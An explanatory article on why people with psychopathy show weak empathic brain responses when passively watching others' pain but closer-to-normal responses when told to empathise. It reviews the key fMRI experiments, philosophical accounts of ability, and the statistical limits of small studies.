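# Why people with psychopathy can empathise but often do not: attention, motivation and missing feeling

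## What is the "can but don't" pattern?

Psychopathy is a personality condition that combines callousness and shallow emotion with manipulation and antisocial behaviour. Many people with the condition read others well enough to charm and deceive them, yet harm them as if their feelings did not count. According to early clinical descriptions recounted in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, highly psychopathic people understood emotional information but seemed unable to let it guide what they did.

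In several later brain-imaging experiments, people with psychopathy responded weakly to another person's pain when they simply watched it, but their responses were closer to normal when an experimenter told them to empathise. The puzzle is why they don't respond this way without being told to. "Can but don't" describes this pattern, although researchers still dispute whether a response on request proves that someone can empathise.

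### Measuring psychopathy

Psychopathy is a matter of degree. According to *Pain Processing in a Social Context*, psychopathic traits follow a normal distribution in the general population, so most people have near-average levels and few have very high or very low ones.

The standard instrument for assessing psychopathy in offenders is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads their file, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. According to Noba's *Psychopathy*, an online textbook chapter, the manual recommends a cut-off of 30 for a diagnosis. Researchers often use people who score below the cut-off for comparison. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) sorted 121 imprisoned men into 37 high scorers (30 or more), 44 intermediate (21 to 29) and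 40 low (20 or less). Men who scored 29 and 30 were therefore in different groups despite differing by only one point.

People with a total of 30 can also be very different from each other. Someone can reach that score with full marks on 15 items and zero on the other five, so two men with the same total may have only ten traits in common. Lack of empathy is one of the 20 items, so a person can reach the cut-off while scoring zero on it. When a study finds that diagnosed people are cold on average, that is partly because lack of empathy counted towards their diagnosis.

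The items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, such as deceitfulness and shallow feeling, and Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial ones. The correlation between them is only about .5, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Noba links Factor 1 to narcissism, low empathy and planned aggression, and Factor 2 to sensation seeking, hot-tempered aggression and drug problems. A high total score that comes mostly from Factor 2 is a rather poor guide to empathy.

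Outside prisons, researchers mostly rely on questionnaires, many of which deliberately leave out crime. The respondents are often students, few of whom score high, and they describe themselves, whereas a PCL-R rater can check a person's story against their file. In *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024) gave the same questionnaires to 315 people from the community and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital. The community group was two thirds women and 24 years old on average, while the patients were mostly men and about ten years older. The patients reported clearly more psychopathic traits (an average of 136 points against 110), but once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, the two groups did not differ significantly in self-reported empathy.

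We cannot safely conclude that the patients empathised as much as everyone else. Their answers to the questions on concern for others were only weakly consistent with one another (internal consistency was .49, and researchers usually want .70), and people who lie easily or know little about their own feelings may not report their empathy accurately. Results from students can suggest what to look for in offenders but cannot replace results from offenders, and "psychopathic traits" is the safer term for what student questionnaires measure.

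### Three things that go by the name of empathy

Suppose a woman shuts a car door on her fingers while a neighbour watches. He may wince and feel something unpleasant himself, which is affective empathy, or sharing to some degree what another person feels. He may also work out that she is in pain, is embarrassed and has forgotten the handbag she left on the car roof, which is cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking. And he may want her to be all right and go to fetch ice, which is empathic concern.

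The three often occur together, but one can occur without the others. In *The anatomy of empathy*, Lockwood (2016) describes affective empathy as a state that matches another person's, together with knowing whose feeling it is. A baby who cries because another baby is crying lacks that knowledge, and psychologists call this emotional contagion. Lockwood describes concern as feeling *for* someone, which need not include sharing their feeling. An experienced nurse, for example, might fetch the ice without wincing. A neighbour who notices the handbag and walks off with it has read the situation correctly but shows no sign of shared feeling or concern.

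One possible explanation is that psychopathy leaves cognitive empathy intact and removes affective empathy. Blair (2005) argued for a version of this in *Responding to the emotions of others*, with the loss confined to a specific form of emotional response. Average scores only partly support this split. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Those higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. In groups defined by antisocial behaviour, the larger deficit was in cognitive empathy, which was 0.43 lower, while affective empathy was 0.11 lower. Some of the poor cognitive empathy in prison samples may therefore be linked more to antisocial behaviour than to psychopathy itself.

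A gap of 0.40 is also smaller than the popular image of the psychopath suggests. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the high-psychopathy group would score above the comparison group's average.

Results depend on whether researchers ask people about their empathy or test it. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, did both with 227 non-offenders. In the test, participants looked at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, picked the right emotion from four words, and then rated from 0 to 9 how much they empathised. With age and gender held constant, psychopathic traits were associated with lower empathy ratings (a correlation of −.35) but were almost unrelated to picking the right word (−.04). In the questionnaire, people high in these traits described themselves as markedly worse at understanding others (−.55). They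 were either underestimating their ability or perhaps reporting how seldom they use it. The empathy ratings in the test were still self-reports, which makes the evidence on affective empathy weaker.

Results for cognitive empathy are similar in offenders. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* found a correlation of 0.09 between PCL-R totals and skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, too small to distinguish from zero. For empathy as a whole, the prison evidence is mixed. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the PCL scales. According to Utanğaç and Lander's summary, the review found no consistent or replicable deficit.

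That doesn't necessarily contradict the pooled figures. A study needs roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, and even Decety and colleagues, who studied 121 prisoners, had only about 40 in each group. Some studies of that size would detect a real but modest difference, and others would miss it.

### What a brain scan can show

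Because self-report is such weak evidence here, many experiments on the "can but don't" pattern measure vicarious activation. This occurs when brain regions that are active during a person's own actions, sensations or emotions are also active while they watch someone else. Lockwood describes the experiment that later studies were modelled on. Singer and colleagues gave participants a painful stimulus in the scanner, and on other trials showed them a cue that their partner, in the same room, was receiving one. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. Other research links these regions to the unpleasantness of pain. The somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how strongly something hurts, responded more to the participants' own pain.

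The overlap is suggestive, but it is only an indirect measure of empathy. A region may respond to another person's pain because the observer shares it, or because something alarming has caught the observer's attention. The overlap also does not show that the same cells are active in both cases. Popular accounts often credit "mirror neurons", cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees the action, but Blair points out that human imaging cannot show that individual neurons do both. Some responses to other people are not shared with the self. Lockwood cites work in which one part of the cingulate tracked someone else's rewards but did not respond to the participant's own.

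Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Researchers use these changes to infer brain activity, on the assumption that a busier region receives more oxygen than it uses. An fMRI "response" is a difference in this signal between two conditions, such as watching a hand being struck and watching a hand being stroked.

The assumption that a stronger signal means more brain activity has recently been challenged. Researchers recorded the usual MRI signal in about 40 healthy people and estimated their oxygen use by feeding further MRI measurements into a model. In around 40 per cent of cases, a stronger signal went with *reduced* activity, according to the Technical University of Munich's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025). That figure is probably far too high. The oxygen estimates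 vary so much between participants that, for about three quarters of the brain locations in question, it is unclear whether oxygen use rose or fell. Where the direction is clear, increases in the signal almost always go with increases in oxygen use, and the mismatches are mostly where the signal decreases.

The Munich group also warns that differences between the brain scans of patients and healthy people may reflect their blood vessels rather than their neurons. Offenders with long histories of drug use could conceivably differ from controls in this way. Comparing the same person under two instructions is less vulnerable to this problem, because his blood vessels are the same in both cases.

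### Ability and propensity

A 2013 experiment by Meffert and colleagues found that offenders with psychopathy showed reduced vicarious activation when they merely witnessed pain, but less of a reduction when asked to empathise. Building on this finding, Keysers and Gazzola proposed in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014) that the ability to empathise should be treated separately from the propensity to do so. Ability is how well a person empathises when trying, under suitable conditions, while propensity is how readily and how often they use that ability unprompted.

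Most earlier studies could not distinguish the ability to empathise from the tendency to do so. In a passive condition, participants watch with no task while researchers record their responses. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* stresses that a weak response there shows that people with psychopathy do not respond normally, but not that they cannot. An instructed condition, in which participants are told to empathise or to intensify what they feel as they watch, may reveal the ability. The same contrast appears in perspective-taking. In the studies that *Rational, emotional, or both?* brings together, people with elevated psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that explicitly demand perspective-taking and considerably worse on tasks that do not.

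Keysers and Gazzola also hypothesised that propensity might be the best predictor of costly helping, which is helping that requires some sacrifice. The idea is appealing because in everyday life there is usually nobody telling people to empathise. Suppose, roughly, that a person's empathy over a year is the strength of their response multiplied by the share of occasions on which it occurs, with 100 for a full response every time. To use invented numbers, someone who responds at 90 per cent of full strength but only one time in ten scores 9, while someone who responds at half strength eight times in ten scores 40. But propensity will predict helping better than ability only if people differ more in how often they respond than in how strongly they respond when they do, and that would have to be measured.

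Keysers also thought the distinction could be useful in practice. "If we can turn capacity into propensity, we could really help them," he told Bioscience Technology for *New findings spur debate* (2013).

A low propensity to empathise means only that a person rarely does so, though the word "propensity" can suggest a motive. Huygen (2018), in *Empathy is a choice*, a report of a lecture by Keysers, explains it as "willingness", and *Kindergarten teachers' compassion fatigue* discusses the theory under the heading of empathic motivation. But a man may rarely respond to others' pain because he would rather not, or because he rarely notices it, and calling both unwillingness assumes the cause before anyone has studied it.

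### Three explanations

According to the attention account, which draws on work by Newman and colleagues, people with psychopathy do not process others' distress because their attention stays fixed on a current goal. Instructing them to empathise helps because it makes the other person's feelings part of that goal.

On the motivational account, people empathise or avoid empathising depending on the benefits and drawbacks they expect. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* applies this idea to psychopathy, raising the question of whether people with psychopathy lack the ability to share feelings or only the motivation. On this account, an instruction to empathise helps because it gives them a reason to make the effort.

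According to the affective-deficit account, which draws heavily on Blair's work, people with psychopathy have a weak emotional response to another person's distress, however well they understand it. On this account, an instruction to empathise only partly restores the response, or leads them to imitate it by other means.

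## Does the brain response become normal when people are asked to empathise?

Three brain-imaging experiments provide most of the evidence that asking people to empathise changes their brain response. Harma Meffert and colleagues ran the first in the Netherlands, and Matthew Shane's laboratory ran the other two in North America. In all three, the instruction narrowed the gap in brain response between people high in psychopathy and other participants, but it is less clear how much of the gap remained.

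### Films of two hands

For *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 control participants. Eighteen is a small number, but such offenders are difficult to scan. Keysers, the senior author, explained in Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) that high-security institutions seldom own a scanner and most judicial systems will not pay for secure transport to a research centre. The Dutch authorities, however, brought the offenders to the university hospital in Groningen.

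The experiment had three runs. In the first, the passive condition, participants watched short clips that showed only the hands of two people, one touching the other in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would watch one of their favourite films. This request did not mention feelings, but it was not quite neutral, because people tend to get involved in their favourite films.

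The researchers then showed participants the same clips again and asked them to empathise with one of the actors and really try to feel what that person was feeling. The content of the clips therefore could not explain any change between the two runs.

In the third run, an experimenter did similar things to the participants' own hands, including slapping them, while they lay in the scanner. The researchers used this run to find the brain regions that respond when a person is touched or hurt, then measured vicarious activation by looking at activity in those regions during the films. The run also checked the offenders' own sensitivity, because a weak response to seeing a slap would reveal little about empathy if they had barely responded to being slapped themselves. According to the review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, they responded to their own pain much as the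 controls did.

The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) reports that when the offenders with psychopathy simply watched, they had weaker activity than the controls in regions that deal with movement, touch and emotion. One might expect the movement and touch regions to respond about as usual if people with psychopathy lacked only the feeling that another person's distress normally causes, but these regions were also less active.

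The gap between the groups' brain responses shrank when participants were asked to empathise. Valeria Gazzola, the second author, said in Medical Xpress that the differences had "almost entirely disappeared", and the University of Groningen described "very little difference" between the groups. The paper's title uses the more cautious phrase "relatively normal". All three descriptions are consistent with some remaining difference.

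The experiment was too small to show that the brain response became normal. With 18 people in one group and 26 in the other, a simple comparison of averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. If the instruction to empathise halved a difference of that size, to about 0.45, the same comparison would miss what remained roughly seven times in ten, and the response would look normal. The claim that the difference shrank is better supported than the claim that it disappeared, because the first claim rests on comparing the same people under two instructions.

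The runs also came in a fixed order. This was sensible, because people who have just tried to feel what the actors feel may keep doing so when asked only to watch. But it means that the second run differed from the first in both instruction and repetition. Responses to a film usually fade when people see it again. If the controls' responses, which started higher, also faded more, the gap would have narrowed somewhat even without the instruction. A further group who watched the clips twice with no instruction would have shown how large this effect was. However, fading could not make the offenders' own responses rise, and the researchers say that the offenders could activate these regions when asked.

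Descriptions of the second instruction differ. Meffert says it asked participants to feel what the actor was feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the task as imagining what the person might be experiencing, which is closer to cognitive empathy. Yandell, in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, a news item for The Scientist, says participants imagined themselves in the other person's situation. Someone could do either of the last two without sharing any feeling. When Decety and colleagues asked prisoners to imagine another person's pain, the responses of the highest scorers remained abnormal. Meffert's wording is the best guide to the instruction, but the scans could not show which of these things each participant actually did. The review also calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the evidence consists entirely of brain activity.

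The best-known description of the result is Keysers's remark to BBC News, quoted by Yandell, that people with psychopathy "have a switch to turn it on and off", and that it seems to be off by default. This goes further than the experiment, in which the researchers instructed offenders to empathise. Nobody observed an offender turning his empathy on to charm someone and off again to hurt them, and both press statements leave open whether people with psychopathy can do this on their own.

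### Concern for people in pain

Arbuckle and Shane (2017), in *Up-regulation of neural indicators of empathic concern in an offender population*, studied concern rather than shared feeling. Participants looked at people in pain, either as they normally would or while deliberately trying to strengthen their concern for them ("up-regulation") or weaken it.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) reports results similar to Meffert's. During ordinary watching, participants high in psychopathy responded weakly in the insula, the anterior cingulate and parts of the prefrontal cortex. When they were given instructions, the difference from other participants was significantly smaller or absent.

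A smaller gap is different from no gap, but Shane and Groat use the same sentence to describe both Meffert's experiment and Arbuckle and Shane's. They also loosely describe participants in both experiments as looking at pictures and trying to lower their concern, whereas Meffert showed films and did not ask participants to lower their concern. Arbuckle and Shane's experiment is therefore a second result in the same direction, but it is little help in judging how much of the gap an instruction removes.

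It is also unclear how well a brain scan can identify concern for another person. Researchers can compare a participant's response to someone else's pain with his response to his own. They can't make the same comparison for concern, because having his hand slapped by an experimenter doesn't make a participant want a stranger to be all right.

### Turning up one's own emotion

Shane and Groat saw a problem with both earlier experiments. People told to empathise can work harder at understanding someone's pain without feeling any more themselves. So the researchers asked participants to change their own emotions instead.

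The researchers recruited people around Albuquerque, New Mexico, in places such as parole offices, halfway houses and drug treatment centres. Of the 85 who signed up, six failed the screening, and the researchers discarded data from 12 more, mostly because of problems with a new electrode cap. That left 67 people on probation or parole: 15 with high PCL-R scores (30 or more), 29 with middle scores (21 to 29) and 23 with low scores (20 or less). Everyone had a felony conviction, so a criminal record by itself cannot explain the differences between the groups.

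Each participant saw 72 pictures, of which 18 were neutral and 54 unpleasant, including snakes, spiders, dead bodies, burn victims and people crying. The word "watch", "increase" or "decrease" appeared for two seconds before each picture. The picture then stayed up for six seconds, and participants rated the strength of their emotion from 1 to 4. The researchers gave no advice on how to strengthen or weaken an emotion, because they wanted to know whether people with psychopathy could do it by any method. They also divided the unpleasant pictures into three matched sets and rotated the sets among the instructions, which avoids the repetition problem in the Dutch experiment. However, the task is not strictly a test of empathy, because some of the pictures, such as those of spiders, have nobody in them to empathise with.

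While watching the unpleasant pictures, the low and middle groups showed activity in the amygdala, the insula and several frontal regions. The high group showed activity only in small areas of the right amygdala and visual cortex. When Shane and Groat compared the groups directly, the high scorers responded less in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex and in two regions further back. Amygdala activity did not differ between the groups, although many theories of psychopathy put the amygdala at the centre of the emotional deficit. Shane and Groat suggest that their mixture of fearful, sad and disgusting pictures may have activated the amygdala unevenly, or that amygdala problems are less prominent in psychopathy than researchers once thought.

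When participants tried to increase their emotion, activity rose in all three groups, in regions including the left insula and the anterior cingulate. The high group's rise was not smaller than the others' in any region. This does not prove that the high scorers caught up, because they would have to rise by more than the others to do so. Suppose, in invented units, that the low scorers go from 10 to 14 and the high scorers from 4 to 8. Both groups rise by 4, so a comparison of the rises finds no difference, but the gap is still 6. In the whole-brain comparison, the high scorers' activity rose by more than the others' only in the right visual cortex.

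The evidence that the high scorers caught up comes mainly from the left insula. Shane and Groat had chosen five small regions to examine more closely, based on earlier research on emotion: the left and right insula, the left and right amygdala, and one region in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. In the left insula, the high scorers responded less than the others when watching but not when trying to increase their emotion, and the effect of the instructions differed significantly between the groups. Across all 67 people, higher PCL-R totals were associated with weaker left-insula responses during watching, but not during the "increase" trials. Drug use does not seem to explain the weaker response. The high scorers had nearly twice as many years of drug use as the low scorers, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for IQ.

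A result in one region out of five is limited evidence that the brain response became normal. If each region independently had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among the five would be about 23 per cent. A false alarm is less likely here because the result was in the insula, where Meffert and colleagues had also looked.

Shane and Groat also compared the high scorers when they were trying to empathise with the other two groups when they were only watching. They found no difference anywhere, even with a lenient statistical threshold. This suggests that people high in psychopathy can, with effort, reach roughly the level that other offenders reach without trying. That is more than we would expect if they could not respond, but less than a normal response on request, which would require them to match other people who are also trying.

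### Trying to feel less

The "decrease" trials were there mainly as a control, and they produced the most awkward result of the experiment. These are the averages for all 67 participants in Shane and Groat's experiment:

| Pictures and instruction | Emotion rating (1 to 4) | Brain activity, compared with watching unpleasant pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, watch | 1.49 | Lower |
| Unpleasant, watch | 2.39 | (baseline) |
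| Unpleasant, increase | 2.77 | Higher |
| Unpleasant, decrease | 2.10 | Higher |

When participants tried to feel less, they reported feeling less, but activity did not fall significantly in any brain region. It rose in several, including the insula on both sides. So the insula became more active whether people tried to strengthen an emotion or weaken it. At least some of the rise in the "increase" trials may therefore reflect the effort of controlling an emotion rather than stronger emotion.

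The instructions to increase and to decrease emotion both demand effort, so Shane and Groat subtracted the activity in the "decrease" trials from the activity in the "increase" trials to leave only the part due to emotion. Across the whole sample, the left insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate were more active when people tried to feel more than when they tried to feel less.

But the pattern came from the middle and high groups. Among the low scorers, only the visual cortex was more active in the "increase" trials, and several frontal and parietal regions were less active. Shane and Groat suggest that people higher in psychopathy may have a wider range between their strongest and weakest responses, and perhaps unusual control over their emotions. Another possibility is that activity in regions such as the insula is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. The low scorers are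 supposed to have normal emotional responses, yet their insula activity did not differ between trying to feel more and trying to feel less. That makes it hard to use insula activity as the standard for a normal response in everyone else.

The participants' ratings of their own emotion do not settle whether the instruction restored a missing feeling. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much emotion they reported under any instruction. Shane and Groat take this as support for their conclusion, since the high scorers, like the others, said they felt more when they tried to. But the high scorers also reported about as much emotion as the others when they were only watching, even though their brains responded less in that condition. If their ratings were accurate, no feeling was missing and the instruction had nothing to restore. If the ratings were inaccurate, they cannot confirm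 that the high scorers felt more in the "increase" trials.

Another analysis gives some support to the ratings. Brain activity and reported emotion rose and fell together from picture to picture in all three groups, most closely in the high scorers. This would not happen if people were picking numbers at random, but it could happen if they tried hard when they saw the word "increase" and then gave a high number because the researchers evidently wanted one.

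Finally, the raters scored the PCL-R from interviews, without reading anyone's file, and Shane and Groat had no measure of how well different raters agreed. The high group averaged 32 points, so an error of two or three points could have put several people on the wrong side of the cut-off. Such errors generally make a real difference between groups harder to find, so they are unlikely to explain the weak responses during watching. They are a more serious worry for the "increase" trials, where the important result is that the researchers found no difference. The high group also had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in those trials.

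### Has anyone repeated these experiments?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of any of the three experiments in offenders diagnosed with psychopathy. Excluding Arbuckle and Shane's sample, the evidence comes from 33 people high in psychopathy, 18 Dutch and 15 American. Two of the three experiments come from the same laboratory.

A later Finnish experiment, included in the systematic review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, bears on the weak response without instruction. Sun and colleagues compared 19 male offenders with psychopathy, 20 autistic men and 19 other men. The offenders' movement and touch regions responded less than those of the third group to every kind of emotional face and voice except crying. The weaker responses agree with what Meffert and colleagues found for hands. The crying result is strange if the core of psychopathy is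 a weak response to distress, although with groups this small it may be chance. Sun and colleagues did not vary the instructions, so their results cannot show whether the offenders would have responded more if they had tried.

Other studies also compare spontaneous and deliberate responses but measure something else, such as perspective-taking in a task with an on-screen avatar. *Rational, emotional, or both?* applied the comparison to moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. Psychopathic traits were related to people's choices only when the dilemmas came with additional feedback about emotions. People with stronger interpersonal and antisocial traits were then more likely to accept the harm, but those with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, were more likely to refuse it, the reverse of what one would expect from people who care little about the victim. The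 researchers regard it as an open question whether deliberately considering others' emotions changes the decisions of psychopathic people, and in which direction.

*Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing behaviour. Violent offenders and a comparison group watched two kinds of video, one meant to arouse empathy and one not. After each video they played a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. The offenders gave away less overall, but both groups gave substantially more after the videos that aroused empathy. The offenders had varying levels of psychopathic traits and were not selected for a diagnosis of psychopathy. The videos also differed in content, whereas Meffert and colleagues changed only the instruction. But Mayer and colleagues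 measured what offenders were willing to give up for someone else, which none of the three scanner experiments did.

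## Does a normal response on request prove a preserved ability?

Even if the instruction in Meffert's experiment had removed the whole gap between the groups, that alone would not show that offenders with psychopathy can empathise. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* infers that they are able to respond to others' feelings but do not do so unprompted, because their responses resembled the controls' when they followed the instruction. Whether this follows depends partly on what "can" means and partly on how much we can conclude from brain scans of a few dozen people.

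### What "can" means

According to the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) traces to Hume, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Keysers and Gazzola's definition of ability, how well someone empathises when trying, is close to this. If the analysis is right, an instructed condition is a good test of ability, because the instruction gets people to try and researchers can see how well they empathise.

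Empathy is hard to classify as an ability, though, because the encyclopedia uses that word only for actions. Speaking French counts but understanding it does not, and sharing a feeling is more like understanding. The neighbour who sees a woman shut her fingers in a car door winces involuntarily. He can choose to look at her hand or imagine the door closing on his own, but a feeling may or may not follow. An offender who tries to empathise does similar things, and the scanner picks up both the effort and any feeling that results.

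The conditional analysis also has well-known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Similarly, an offender might respond to others' pain whenever he tries and yet be unable to start trying by himself. If a patient stood up when a nurse told him to but otherwise sat in his chair all day, we would hesitate to say that he can get up whenever he likes. The experiments show that offenders can try when someone asks them to, but in everyday life usually nobody asks them.

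The analysis can also be too strict. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses has not lost the ability to putt. Likewise, failing to respond on request does not prove that someone cannot empathise. The high scorers whom Decety and colleagues asked to imagine another person's pain may have been unable to respond normally, or the instruction may have been a poor way to bring out the response. The same caution applies to *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (Deming, Dargis and colleagues, 2020).

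One success does not prove much either, since anyone who rolls a six was in some sense able to roll it. The philosopher Romy Jaster therefore suggests, roughly, that people have an ability to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. Researchers would then have to say which situations are relevant. Meffert's offenders watched a series of clips, so their response was not a fluke on a single clip. But they were always lying still in a scanner, with nothing to gain by ignoring the pain on the screen. An argument about money is a different situation, and some philosophers call an ability that works only in a narrow range of conditions "local".

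People can also have an ability that they cannot use at the moment. A trained tennis player without a racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, because she cannot serve now. An offender might likewise have the general ability to empathise but be unable to use it halfway through a robbery. A normal response in the scanner is evidence of the general ability, but only weak evidence of what he could have felt during the robbery.

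Perhaps the most favourable way to understand "can but don't" is as a masked disposition. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam will not break if someone strikes it, but it is still fragile, and the packing masks this. Psychopathy might leave the disposition to empathise intact but masked by something else, such as a fixed goal or a wish not to feel, and the instruction to empathise would remove the mask. Some philosophers define abilities as dispositions to do something when trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

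Alternatively, an instruction to empathise could produce the usual brain response by an unusual route, for example by leading the offender to remember being slapped or to concentrate hard on the picture. In the same way, a steel cup with a small explosive charge attached will break when struck, although steel is not fragile. To tell this apart from a masked disposition, researchers need to know how the response came about, not just how large it was.

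### From an active region to a shared feeling

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is in a particular mental state. Its reliability depends largely on how often the region is active when the person is not in that state.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insula is active 80 per cent of the time when people share someone's pain and 40 per cent of the time when they do not. If we assume at first that a participant is as likely to share the pain as not, an active insula should raise our estimate of the probability that they share it from 50 per cent to 67 per cent (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20)). If the insula is instead active 70 per cent of the time when people do not share the pain, the estimate rises only to 53 per cent, so the scan provides almost no information about whether the participant shares it.

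An instruction probably raises this second figure. People who are trying to empathise also concentrate, search their memories and check how they are doing, and any of these might activate the insula without a shared feeling. In Shane and Groat's experiment, insula activity rose even when participants were trying to feel less. So the same level of activity is weaker evidence of feeling in the instructed condition than in the passive one, but the claim about ability depends on the instructed condition.

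Meffert and colleagues counted only activity in regions that also respond to the participant's own touch and pain, which rules out many kinds of general effort as the explanation. But a participant could still produce this activity by thinking about his own hand and forgetting about the person on the screen.

Participants may also simply be complying. When told to "try to feel what that person is feeling", they know what the researchers hope to see, and someone eager to cooperate may work hard to produce it. One could even take the result as evidence that people with psychopathy can hide a lack of empathy when the occasion calls for it. They could do this by imagining something painful, without knowing anything about the insula.

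Bodily responses such as heart rate could provide a second kind of evidence, but so far they have helped little. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* describes two earlier experiments that recorded such responses while people watched emotional material normally, or while they tried to experience or suppress their emotions. In one, high and low scorers on psychopathy did not differ physiologically, so there was no deficit that instructions could remove. The other found only a vague relationship between the affective traits and variability in heart rate.

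Nor can we credit the instruction with all of the change in Meffert's experiment, since the instructed run always came second.

### What "no significant difference" means in a small study

To see how large a difference Meffert's experiment could detect with groups of 18 and 26, we first need the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages. Measured in standard deviations, this is

√(1/18 + 1/26) = 0.307

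A result counts as significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is about 1.96 times this uncertainty. For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 times the uncertainty beyond it, or 2.8 times in total:

2.8 × 0.307 = 0.86

A small correction for the sample size brings this to 0.88. The same method gives the chance of missing differences of other sizes:

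| True difference (standard deviations) | Chance that a study of 18 and 26 people misses it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 18% |

Campos and colleagues found a pooled gap in affective empathy of 0.40 standard deviations. If a gap that large remained in brain activity after the instruction, a study the size of Meffert's would find no significant difference three times out of four. Even if the two groups' averages were equal, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a deficit of 0.62 standard deviations to an advantage of 0.62.

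These figures are for a single comparison. Brain-imaging researchers make thousands at once, so they set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Shane and Groat, who had 15 high scorers and 52 others, used a threshold of 0.001 and a minimum cluster size for their whole-brain comparisons. At any one point in the brain, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations for a comparison this strict to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Shane and Groat found no region where the high scorers' activity rose less than the others', but they could have missed substantial differences.

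Shane and Groat predicted no significant difference between high scorers who were trying to feel more and other offenders who were only watching, and said this result would show that the two levels were equal. But the smaller a study is, the more likely it is to produce a non-significant result even when there is a real difference.

Another useful test is whether the instruction changed the gap between the groups (a group-by-instruction interaction). This test is needed even when the gap is significant in the passive condition and not in the instructed one, because that pattern can appear when the gap has changed little. For example, with groups of 18 and 26 people, a gap of 0.70 during watching would be significant and a gap of 0.50 on request would not, although the gap has shrunk by only 0.20. If each person's responses in the two conditions correlate at .5, the gap would have to shrink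 by about 0.62 for the change itself to be significant.

Shane and Groat did find a significant interaction in the left insula, but their test covered three groups and all four kinds of trial, including the neutral pictures and the attempts to feel less. The interaction shows that the pattern across trials differed between the groups, but not specifically that the gap between them shrank when participants went from watching to trying to feel more.

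An interaction also cannot show that the gap has closed, because a gap that falls from 1.2 to 0.6 has changed a lot but is still large. To show that it has closed, researchers need an equivalence test, which *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, by Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, explains. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences at least that large. If they choose 0.40, the 90 per cent confidence interval has to fit between −0.40 and 0.40. With Meffert's groups of 18 and 26 people, the interval extends 0.52 on each side of the measured difference, so the experiment could not have passed even if the groups' averages had been identical. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the groups really are equal, researchers would need about 107 people in each group, or about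 six times as many offenders as Meffert had.

Keysers and Gazzola, who both worked on Meffert's experiment, later wrote *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence* (2020) with Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. They explain that the usual statistical tests can establish that an effect exists but not that it is absent. They recommend Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. By convention, a factor of 3 in favour of "no difference" counts as moderate evidence that there is none.

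A Bayes factor does not make a small study conclusive. With groups of 18 and 26 people and identical averages, a common default version of the test gives a factor of about 3.3, which just counts as moderate evidence of no difference. But the confidence interval still includes a deficit of 0.62 standard deviations. *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* warns that default Bayes factors can favour "no difference" when the data are also consistent with medium to large effects.

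### Is the pattern special to psychopathy?

In 2014, Steven Gillespie, Joseph McCleery and Lindsay Oberman responded to Meffert's experiment with a letter in *Brain*, which had published it. According to the University of Birmingham's *Letter published in the journal Brain in reply to a study*, they compared its findings with similar research on autism. They concluded that in autistic people, activity in the brain's empathy system seems to depend on whether they personally know the person they are watching. People with psychopathy, by contrast, may show "a complete failure of empathy", which might help to explain why they use aggression to get what they want.

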